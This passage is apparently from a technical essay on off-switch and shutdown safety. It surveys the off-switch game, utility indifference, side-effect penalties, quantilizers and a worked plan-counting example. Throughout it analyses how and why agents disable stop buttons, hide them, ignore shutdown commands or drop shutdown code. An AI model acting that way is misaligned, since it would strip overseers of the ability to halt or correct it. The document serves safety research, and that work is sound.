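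*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she says no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

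The earlier condition still applies, but *V* must now be the average value of the action *in the cases where the human would stop it*. Alice would stop bookings worth between −40 and 0, which average −20. Bypassing her changes the expected value by 0.4 × (−20) = −8, so Rob would be worse off even if bypassing her had no other downside. For the coffee robot, by contrast, a press, like a lightning strike, carries no information about whether the coffee is worth fetching.

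Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human stops exactly those actions that would make her worse off, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

Human error weakens the result, especially when the robot is confident. In another of Neth's cases, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if she answers accurately. If her answers misreport what she wants more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not give the child an off switch.

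They also derive a formula for this balance. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ is how steeply the human's chance of approving an action rises with its true value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The more uncertain the robot is and the better the human's judgment, the more reason the robot has to wait for her decision. Making the robot extremely uncertain is not a solution, because it would then defer so much that it would be of little use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes.

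Private information can defeat deference even when the human makes no mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

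| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Although both want the same outcome, the best joint policy bypasses the switch half the time. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

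The reward functions the robot considers possible also have to include the correct one. In Carey's game, the robot is unsure about one number in its reward function, but the flipped sign makes the harmful path look best whatever that number is. Before Carey hard-codes the shutdown, the faulty robot ignores the shutdown command because nothing the human does could change which path it ranks best. This is a serious weakness because operators want a stop button mainly for when something else has gone wrong.

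Neth draws a similar conclusion about misleading answers. The off-switch game was meant to work without designers having to specify human preferences correctly. But once the robot takes into account that answers may be mistaken, its deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs are presumably just as hard to get right.

### Agents that will not pay to stay on

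The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed removing the motive more directly. Thorstad describes Thornley's 2024 theorem about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. If the agent's preferences meet six conditions, it reliably prevents a press when it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably causes a press when it prefers what it expects to happen after one. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself.

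Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes could do the same, and could also take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. This objection depends on the agent caring about those wishes, whereas Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if training has left the agent caring only about paperclips.

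*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. Such an agent prefers making more paperclips to making fewer if the shutdown time is the same, but has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who doesn't mind which ice cream flavour a wheel selects will not pay the seller to bias the spin.

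In his example, a paperclip-making agent can allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip resisting it. The table gives the total number of paperclips in each case, with its probability.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options one column at a time and ignores the probabilities. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in each column, so the agent allows it. In effect, the proposal removes *pV* from the comparison and leaves only *c*.

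Thornley's proof that an agent will not resist shutdown applies only if resisting leaves the agent worse off. It explicitly requires that, for every way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every possible length of time before shutdown and better for at least one. If breaking the shutdown button happens to save the agent time, this condition fails and the proof does not rule out resistance.

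Thorstad's main objection concerns performance. He compares the agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley responds to a similar example by saying that the tax dodger would rather stay out of jail, whereas the agent has no such preference for a later shutdown, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

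An agent that doesn't care how soon it is shut down may still serve its users poorly. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that penalizes them for repeatedly choosing the same game length. Thorstad reports that in gridworlds the agents scored close to the maximum, both for being indifferent to length and for collecting coins within the length they chose. But such an agent picks at random between a two-step game and a five-step game, however many coins the longer one offers. If a delivery robot with these preferences treated a flat battery as an early shutdown, it might not spend a minute recharging.

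### Scoring around the safeguard

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that keeps the agent's preference for finishing but stops it from gaining reward through its effect on the safeguard. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate," meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. When the agent evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

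In one example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into the river, and an ordinary agent does this to earn the 10. Under the new objective, the agent calculates as if the person would still be on the path after a push, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

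For a stop button, the objective would score every plan as if pressing the button would still halt the robot. In the 1% case, unplugging the button would score 98.5 and leaving it alone would score 99. But if the button broke for some other reason, the robot would keep working and have no incentive to repair it.

Because side effects remain possible, the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable," meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Designers also need a simulator or extra assumptions to calculate the score, because they generally cannot measure these effects over more than one step through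 experiments alone.

Choosing what to mark as delicate is also difficult. If the designer marks the button but not the person who presses it, the robot can still gain by blocking the door.

### How the rate should change

A safeguard is *binding* if leaving it working would stop the agent from reaching its goal. An agent that disables a safeguard as a means to its goal does so because it expects the safeguard to bind. Observers should therefore see targeted circumvention become more frequent as *p* rises and disappear when the safeguard doesn't bind.

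A single agent facing a single task should switch abruptly at *p* = *c*/*V*, but across many tasks the change should be gradual. Suppose finishing is always worth 100 and the cost of disabling the safeguard is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An agent that follows the rule exactly will disable the safeguard in no tasks when *p* is zero, 5% when *p* is 0.1%, half when *p* is 1%, and practically all when *p* is 2%. A robot that cuts cables only because they lie on its shortest route should cut them equally often at all four values of *p*, as should one that disables buttons as an end in itself.

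Setting *p* to zero resembles the guarantee test of Ward and colleagues, because the agent already has what it would have gained by disabling the safeguard. Varying *p* in steps also tests attempts to remove the motive for disabling it. If training on Thornley's proposal has worked, raising *p* should not make an agent willing to sacrifice more to disable its button.

The relevant *p* is the agent's own estimate, so an agent that mistakes a harmless log for a kill switch has as much reason to delete the log as it would to delete a real kill switch.

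## When the safeguard is damaged in passing

An agent that has nothing to gain from disabling a safeguard can still disable it. The safeguard may stand in the way, like the cable on the robot's shortest route. It may take up something the task needs. For example, an agent short of disk space might delete the largest files it can find, which happen to be the audit logs. The safeguard may also depend on something the task changes. If an agent renames a table while tidying a database, a monitor that looks for the old name will stop raising alarms. Or the agent may leave the safeguard out of something it builds. When it rewrites an old payment program in a new language, it might drop the spending limit because the required tests don't check for one.

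All four agents would have done the same thing if the safeguard had already stopped working, so the circumvention is incidental in each case.

### What the rate depends on

A task's footprint is everything the agent moves, uses up, changes or replaces while doing it. The more this footprint overlaps with what a safeguard relies on, the more likely the agent is to damage the safeguard in passing. The chance of being stopped doesn't affect this, although it helps determine whether an agent would gain from disabling a safeguard deliberately. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The same robot would do this often where rugs cover most of the floor and seldom elsewhere.

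Evidence from language models is less clear than it first looks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded changes that the user had not authorised. Models made such changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 9.4% when the task item was largely self-contained and 22.1% when it was part of something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting.

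That gap comes from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The models should have asked which one the user meant, and they guessed far more often when the items were linked. Without the ambiguous requests, the rate calculated from the published figures is about 9% in both settings. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that linked records raise the rate when the request is clear.

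An agent can also cause incidental damage while pursuing a well-chosen goal. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars' models didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds away. Likewise, a robot that is scored highly for keeping a button working will still cut the button's cable if the cable isn't on its map.

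### Utility indifference

Utility indifference is a safeguard that compensates an agent exactly for being shut down. It can fail even though the agent has no motive to attack it. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the first version. Soares and colleagues studied a variant in a model where the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again.

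The designers supply two scoring functions. *U*<sub>N</sub> scores normal work and *U*<sub>S</sub> scores shutting down properly. If *a* is the agent's first action, its combined score is

*U* = *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button,

*U* = *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if somebody does,

where *f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*].

The first part of *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can no longer change *f*, so it does best by scoring well on *U*<sub>S</sub>, which means shutting down.

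Before that, the agent has to estimate the value of each first action *a*. If somebody presses the button, it expects E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*] plus *f*(*a*). The two *U*<sub>S</sub> terms cancel and leave E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*], which is also what it expects if nobody presses the button. The value of the action therefore doesn't depend on the probability of a press, so the agent won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

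The same cancellation removes the agent's reason to keep the shutdown system working. Suppose the agent has to write the control software for the construction machines. If nobody presses the button, software that ignores the stop signal is worth 100, and software that obeys it is worth 99 because it takes longer to write. If somebody presses the button, the shutdown score is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they don't. The agent can also give up 0.5 to hide the button, which reduces the chance of a press from 10% to 1%.

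| Software | Button | Average without *f* | Average with *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Left alone | 89.1 | 99 |
| Obeys | Hidden | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| Ignores | Left alone | −10 | 100 |
| Ignores | Hidden | 88.5 | 99.5 |

Adding *f* stops the agent from hiding the button, but the agent then writes software that ignores the button instead of software that obeys it. The bad shutdown score doesn't deter it, because *f* rises to 1,100 to make up for the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the saving is or how bad the result is after a press.

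They also prove that, until it observes a press, the agent acts exactly like one that maximizes *U*<sub>N</sub> and believes nobody will ever press the button. Such an agent has no reason to disable the button, but it also has no reason to keep it working, just as a homeowner who is certain there will never be a fire has no reason to change the smoke alarm's battery.

This is hard to repair because two of the designers' aims conflict. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that builds only systems that obey shutdown commands, and that otherwise maximizes *U*<sub>N</sub>. But making those systems obey takes time and effort that a pure *U*<sub>N</sub> maximizer would put into its task. The researchers could not say how much time and effort the agent should be willing to divert. Setting no limit is also a bad answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that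 it can still shut down.

Indifference doesn't remove every motive for tampering either. The agent values an action by what it expects if nobody presses the button, so the value depends on whether presses coincide with good or bad outcomes. Suppose a coin toss earns the agent 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and a mechanical arm will press the button on heads. If nobody presses the button, the coin must have landed tails, so the agent values this arrangement at 0. Removing the arm raises the value to 5, and if the agent removes it for that reason, the circumvention is targeted.

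### Code that nobody carries over

In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky recommends building agents that leave most safety measures alone rather than agents that are enthusiastic about them. An agent that wanted to repair a damaged off-switch, for instance, might substitute its own ideas of what an off-switch should do. He makes an exception for safety measures that are part of the agent's own code, because an agent that is indifferent to that code will tend to leave it out the next time it rewrites itself.

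A physical button stays on the wall if nobody touches it, but code gets into a new version only if whoever writes that version includes it. An agent's indifference therefore protects the button fairly well, at least if its work takes it nowhere near the cable, but does little to preserve the code.

An agent can also drop its shutdown code deliberately. Arbital describes an agent that wants to make paperclips and removes the code because a shutdown would mean fewer paperclips. An indifferent agent could drop the same code because copying it takes effort. A reviewer comparing the old and new versions would see the same deletion in both cases.

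### Penalties for side effects

Designers could add a reward for keeping the button working, but they would have to think of every safeguard the agent might damage. Researchers have therefore tried to penalize side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break such a penalty into two design choices, a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. A weight then balances the penalty against the task. If *r* is the reward for the task, the agent receives

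*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*, *s*′)

at each step. Here *s* is the state the agent has produced and *s*′ is the *baseline*, a state to compare it with, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* *d* gives the size of the difference, and *β* is the penalty's weight. The weight should be high enough that an agent walks around a vase to save it, but low enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs.

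Krakovna and colleagues' own measure is *relative reachability*. It counts how many states of the world the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach, as a share of all states. Another version also counts states that have become slower to reach. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, and gives the maximum penalty whenever it can't. Under that measure, breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one.

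Suppose the delivery robot's room has 1,000 possible states and the button works in 500 of them. A robot that cuts the cable and can't mend it loses access to all 500, so *d* is 0.5. If the robot loses five points by going around the cable, and the penalty for cutting it applies once, the robot will go around when *β* is above 10, without having to be told that the cable matters.

This calculation does not include the robot's reason for acting. A robot that cuts the cable to save time receives the same penalty as one that cuts it to avoid being halted. A robot that pulls the plug to avoid being halted, but could put it back, receives no penalty under the simpler version of relative reachability, because it can still reach every state. Since the penalty depends on how lasting the damage is, it can deter an accident but fail to deter a deliberate, reversible act.

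### Passing damage and the off-switch

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested penalties on both kinds of circumvention. Their own method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of extra goals and penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could achieve them. For an action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

*λ* · Σ |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅).

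*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* is the weight. Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random and found that as few as five could be enough, which suggests a side effect that hampers one goal usually hampers many others.

The agents ran in five small gridworlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. In another, the shortest path runs into a person. In a third, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and a hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect, whether that was wedging the crate, hitting the person or disabling the switch. The table shows what four of the agents did.

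| Agent | Wedged the crate | Hit the person | Disabled the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | No | No | No |

Two of the penalties prevented the passing damage but not the deliberate disabling. If the agent does nothing in the off-switch world, it shuts down and can achieve nothing more. Disabling the switch therefore leaves it able to do more than if it had done nothing, so a penalty that counts only losses of ability doesn't apply. The full version of attainable utility preservation also counts gains in ability, so it penalizes the agent for staying on.

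Even the full version works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose one of the extra goals earns 1 for every step the agent stays on, with later steps counting slightly less. At the discount rate Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the difference over one step is only 1. If the agent looks far enough ahead to include the shutdown, the difference is about 250. A version of the agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch.

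Krakovna and colleagues found the same split between penalties for losses and penalties for all changes when they used a baseline in which the agent did nothing from the start, but the pattern didn't hold in Leike and colleagues' gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalizing gains can deter an agent from making changes that people want. For example, a penalty on all changes could discourage the robot from repairing a button that is already broken.

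### Choosing the baseline

A baseline can also give an agent new reasons to interfere. One obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. By the same reasoning, a robot might stop an electrician from replacing an old stop button.

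Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids that problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that was carrying it to destruction. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so several of the agents collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues proposed resetting the baseline at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. This removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but it can also remove its reason to prevent damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken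 vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

Their alternative rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. To avoid the sushi problem, the reward includes only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. They say the agent has an *interference incentive* if some policy earns more than the default when the reward for the current task is set to zero. They prove that their method creates no such incentive when actions have fully predictable results.

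In small gridworlds, an exact version of the method avoided both the side effects and the interference. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the largest gridworld, which had three coins to collect and three boxes in the way. A neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

### Larger test environments

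*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating some patterns or removing others. Green patterns earn it nothing but are easily damaged, and a separate score, hidden from the agent, measures that damage.

Agents trained only to earn points walked through the green patterns when that was the quickest way. Damage fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents stopped moving aimlessly, then levelled off while they kept improving at the task. An agent that is indifferent to a safeguard may likewise become more skilled without becoming less likely to damage it.

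On levels where the agent had to remove patterns, a simple penalty for changing cells from their starting state reduced the damage, but agents also earned fewer points. Agents without a penalty earned 76% of the available points and did 27% of the possible damage to green patterns. With the highest penalty weight, they earned 53% and did 10%. But on levels where some cells kept producing new life at random, even the mildest penalty raised disruption of these random patterns from 9% to 91%, because it rewarded agents for returning the board to its starting state.

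*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using a single extra goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. The agents caused between 28% and about 75% as many side effects as agents trained without a penalty, and earned less reward on only one task. When the penalty was weighted too heavily, the agent stopped moving.

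Finding a suitable weight is a general problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the range of good weights is narrow, one reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the weight while the agent is running, which gives formal guarantees on how often the agent breaks its limits.

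A better weight doesn't address Lindner and colleagues' other main objection, that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. In their chemical plant example, a penalty on each kilogram of waste may favor a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A stop button is likewise a small part of a building, and a general penalty might penalize breaking it less than rearranging the furniture. Designers can give the button extra weight, but then they again have to list the safeguards they want to protect.

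Most of this work trained agents in simulated worlds. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by testing finished models, though some systems block tool calls that would be hard to reverse. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will pay to avoid driving over animals. The benchmark shows the model the animal and the price of avoiding it, so a model that drives on has chosen not to pay. All the models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

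## Counting both kinds in a small plan space

When a plan space is small enough, we can list every plan and count how many disable the stop button. The following example uses invented numbers. It shows how an estimate depends on how we count the plans, but not how often a real robot would disable anything.

The box-carrying robot starts on tile (0,0) and has to deliver its box to tile (3,3), three tiles to the right and three up. A plan is a list of seven steps, each of them "right", "up" or "pull". "Pull" unplugs the stop button if the robot is on the tile with the plug, and does nothing anywhere else. The robot succeeds if it is on (3,3) after the seventh step. The floor continues past that tile, so a fourth "right" takes the robot too far. With three options at each of seven steps, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 plans.

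A plan that ends on (3,3) must contain three rights, three ups and one pull, in any order. There are 7!/(3! × 3! × 1!) = 140 such plans. They combine 20 routes with seven possible positions for the pull, which is usually a spare step.

The button's cable runs across tile (2,1), and the plug is at (0,2). The robot can reach (2,1) in three ways and continue from there to the goal in three ways, so 9 of the 20 routes cross the cable. The pull can come at any of seven moments on each route, so 63 of the 140 plans, or 45%, cross the cable. To pull the plug, the robot must move up twice and then pull. It can then make its last four moves in any of four orders, so 4 plans, or 2.9%, pull the plug. No plan does both, because the robot never moves down. Altogether, 67 of the 140 plans, or 48%, disable the button.

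If nobody will press the button, a robot that selects plans only for delivery has no reason to prefer these 67 plans to the other 73. Any circumvention is then incidental, even in the four plans that pull the plug, because the robot had to use its spare step on something.

### A supervisor presses the button

Now suppose a supervisor will press the button after the fourth step, and the robot can predict this. The robot needs six moves to reach the goal, so a working button always stops it before it gets there. Plans that cross the cable do so by the fourth step, and plans that pull the plug do so at the third, so all 67 plans that disable the button still deliver the box. The other 73 fail. The share of successful plans that disable the safeguard therefore rises from 48% to 100%.

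The 63 plans that cross the cable are the same sequences of steps as before, but their success now depends on the crossing. An agent that selects for success chooses them partly because they cross the cable, so the circumvention is targeted under the guarantee test described earlier. If the robot had picked one of the 2,187 plans at random, the same crossing would still be incidental.

Even a tiny chance of a press is enough to make the robot disable the button, because every plan takes seven steps and disabling the button doesn't make a plan longer. A full search that breaks ties at random disables the button 48% of the time if a press is impossible, and 100% of the time if the chance of a press is one in a million. If the supervisor presses the button after the second step, no plan can disable it soon enough, so every plan fails.

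If the designers then armour the cable so that the wheels can't cut it, only the 4 plans that pull the plug still succeed when the supervisor presses the button. Those 4 make up 0.18% of the 2,187 plans.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention in automated planning that a sequence counts as a plan only if it reaches the goal. The paper's software calculates the share of such plans that contain a given action. In the paper's example, a researcher has to wake up and give a conference talk. All the plans include waking up, half include getting ready, and none include continuing to sleep.

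Planning researchers call an action that occurs in every successful plan a *landmark*. Pulling the plug is a landmark once the cable has armour. Before that, the room has no such landmark, because 94% of the successful plans cross the cable and 6% pull the plug. All of these plans disable the button, but an engineer who looked only for an action common to all of them would miss this.

### Choosing the best of several plans

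An agent seldom draws one plan at random or examines every plan. *Best-of-n selection* is a simple model of an agent between these extremes. The agent draws *n* plans from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan before selection, and keeps the one with the highest score. In this example, the base distribution makes all 2,187 plans equally likely.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities. Arrange the plans from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, and give each plan a stretch as long as its base probability. Drawing a plan is then like picking a random point on the line, and the best of *n* plans corresponds to the point furthest to the right. All *n* points fall to the left of a position *τ* with probability *τⁿ*. If a plan's stretch runs from *F*⁻ to *F*, the agent therefore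 selects it with probability

*Fⁿ* − (*F*⁻)*ⁿ*.

If the score is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, the successful plans together occupy an interval at the right-hand end. When their total base probability is *p*, the agent finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The table shows how often different selectors deliver the box despite the press, which in every case involves disabling the button. The last row is for a *quantilizer*, which draws at random from the best-scoring part of the base distribution.

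| Selector | Cable exposed (67 successful plans) | Cable armoured (4 successful plans) |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 3.1% | 0.18% |
| Best of 100 draws | 96% | 17% |
| Best of 1,000 draws | Over 99.9% | 84% |
| Full search | 100% | 100% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 100% | 18% |

Armouring the cable helps a great deal against an agent that considers 100 plans, but not at all against a full search. When nobody will press the button, though, considering more plans barely changes the rate of circumvention. An agent that picks the best of 100 plans almost always finds one that delivers, and it disables the button 48% of the time, the same rate as a full search.

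The armoured column leaves out plans that pull the plug but don't deliver the box. There are 175 of them, so a single random draw pulls the plug 8.2% of the time, nearly always without delivering the box. Someone who watched only the plug would see a robot with a weak search pull it fairly often. As the search gets stronger, these pointless pulls disappear, and pulls from the four plans that also deliver the box replace them.

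*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing a weak search can mislead. If a problem occurs only in the top fraction *δ* of plans, best-of-*n* selection picks one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *δ*)*ⁿ*, which is at most *nδ*. The problem therefore has little effect until *n* approaches 1/*δ*, which is about 547 draws in the armoured room. With 64 draws, about half the selections come from the top 1% of plans.

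They also observed the effect with real models. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and a second model, called a reward model, scored them. When one reward model saw the answers without the questions, its choices were most accurate when it chose from 4 answers and about six percentage points less accurate when it chose from 256. Its accuracy did not decline in this way when it also saw the questions. On public test data from several fields, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

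### Plans that a test never draws

The same arithmetic limits what an evaluation can find. If engineers test 50 random plans in the armoured room, they have a 91% chance of missing all four successful ones. If the robot then draws a plan at random for each of 5,000 deliveries, they should expect it to use one of those four about nine times. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) calls this the *hidden-mode regime*, in which the expected number of rare cases is far below one in the test and around one or more in deployment.

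Testers can sometimes forecast behaviour they haven't seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the test questions that came closest to producing a harmful output, and could predict how often worse questions would appear in deployment. This method requires a gradual progression from near misses to failures. The armoured room has no such progression, since the other 2,183 plans all score 0. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* describes the same difficulty when a rare component is missing from the test sample, where a forecast fitted to ordinary cases contains no information about that component.

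### Drawing from the top fraction

MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer's base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction *q*. It imitates the base distribution when *q* = 1 and becomes a full search as *q* approaches 0.

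Taylor proved a bound on how much harm this selection can add. Let *p*(*a*) be a plan's base probability. The top fraction has a total base probability of *q*, so to make the probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each plan's probability by *q*. Plans outside the top fraction get 0, and tied plans at the edge get something in between. For every plan,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*,

where *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Adding this up over all the plans that circumvent a safeguard gives

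Pr<sub>*Q*</sub>(circumvention) ≤ Pr<sub>*p*</sub>(circumvention)/*q*.

The same argument works for any cost that is never negative. If we multiply both sides of the first inequality by each plan's cost and add over all plans, we find that the expected cost under the quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost under the base distribution. Drawing from the top 10% can therefore multiply the expected cost by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% by at most 100.

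In the armoured room, the four successful plans have a combined base probability of 0.183%, so a quantilizer that uses the top 1% can choose them at most 18.3% of the time. It reaches this limit because all four are in the top 1%, which contains just under 22 plans' worth of probability. Best-of-100 selection has the same limit, since it can multiply a plan's base probability by at most 100, and it comes close, choosing one of the four 17% of the time.

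When the cable is exposed, the bound is useless, because successful circumventing plans have a base probability of 3.1%, and dividing that by 1% gives more than 100%. A quantilizer protects against harmful plans that are rare in the base distribution, so it works much better when the cable is armoured.

Quantilizing is also the best strategy with this guarantee. If a selector gave some plan more than 1/*q* times its base probability, and that plan carried all the cost, the selector would break the bound. A selector that must be safe for every possible cost therefore can't exceed this cap for any plan. It gets the most utility by raising the best plans to the cap, as a quantilizer does.

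Penalizing unusual plans doesn't achieve the same thing. *When to use quantilization* considers an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for choosing an action that is improbable under the base distribution. This agent tends to settle on one fixed action, and its losses are unlimited if that action is harmful. In the grid, all plans are equally probable, so they all get the same penalty, and an agent that searches every plan still pulls the plug.

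### Choosing how hard to select

In this grid, a good value for *q* is 6.4%, the share of the plan space made up by the 140 delivering plans, but a designer would need the counts to find it. At that value, the robot always delivers when nobody presses the button. If the supervisor presses it and the cable has armour, the robot gets past the button only 2.9% of the time. Lowering *q* further does not improve ordinary deliveries, but when the supervisor presses the button, it raises the circumvention rate to 18% at *q* = 1% and 100% at *q* = 0.18%.

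*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this danger to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. If people supply it by demonstrating the task, the bound depends on how safely they behave. Suppose one demonstration in 10,000 includes pulling the plug. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% will pull it at most 1% of the time. But if the demonstrators pull it in one run out of 50, the bound again gives no protection.

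The guarantee also covers only harms. According to *when to use quantilization*, quantilization suits tasks where an action may be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If hidden benefits matter as well, a quantilizer may keep the base distribution's harms and lose the benefits that balanced them. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

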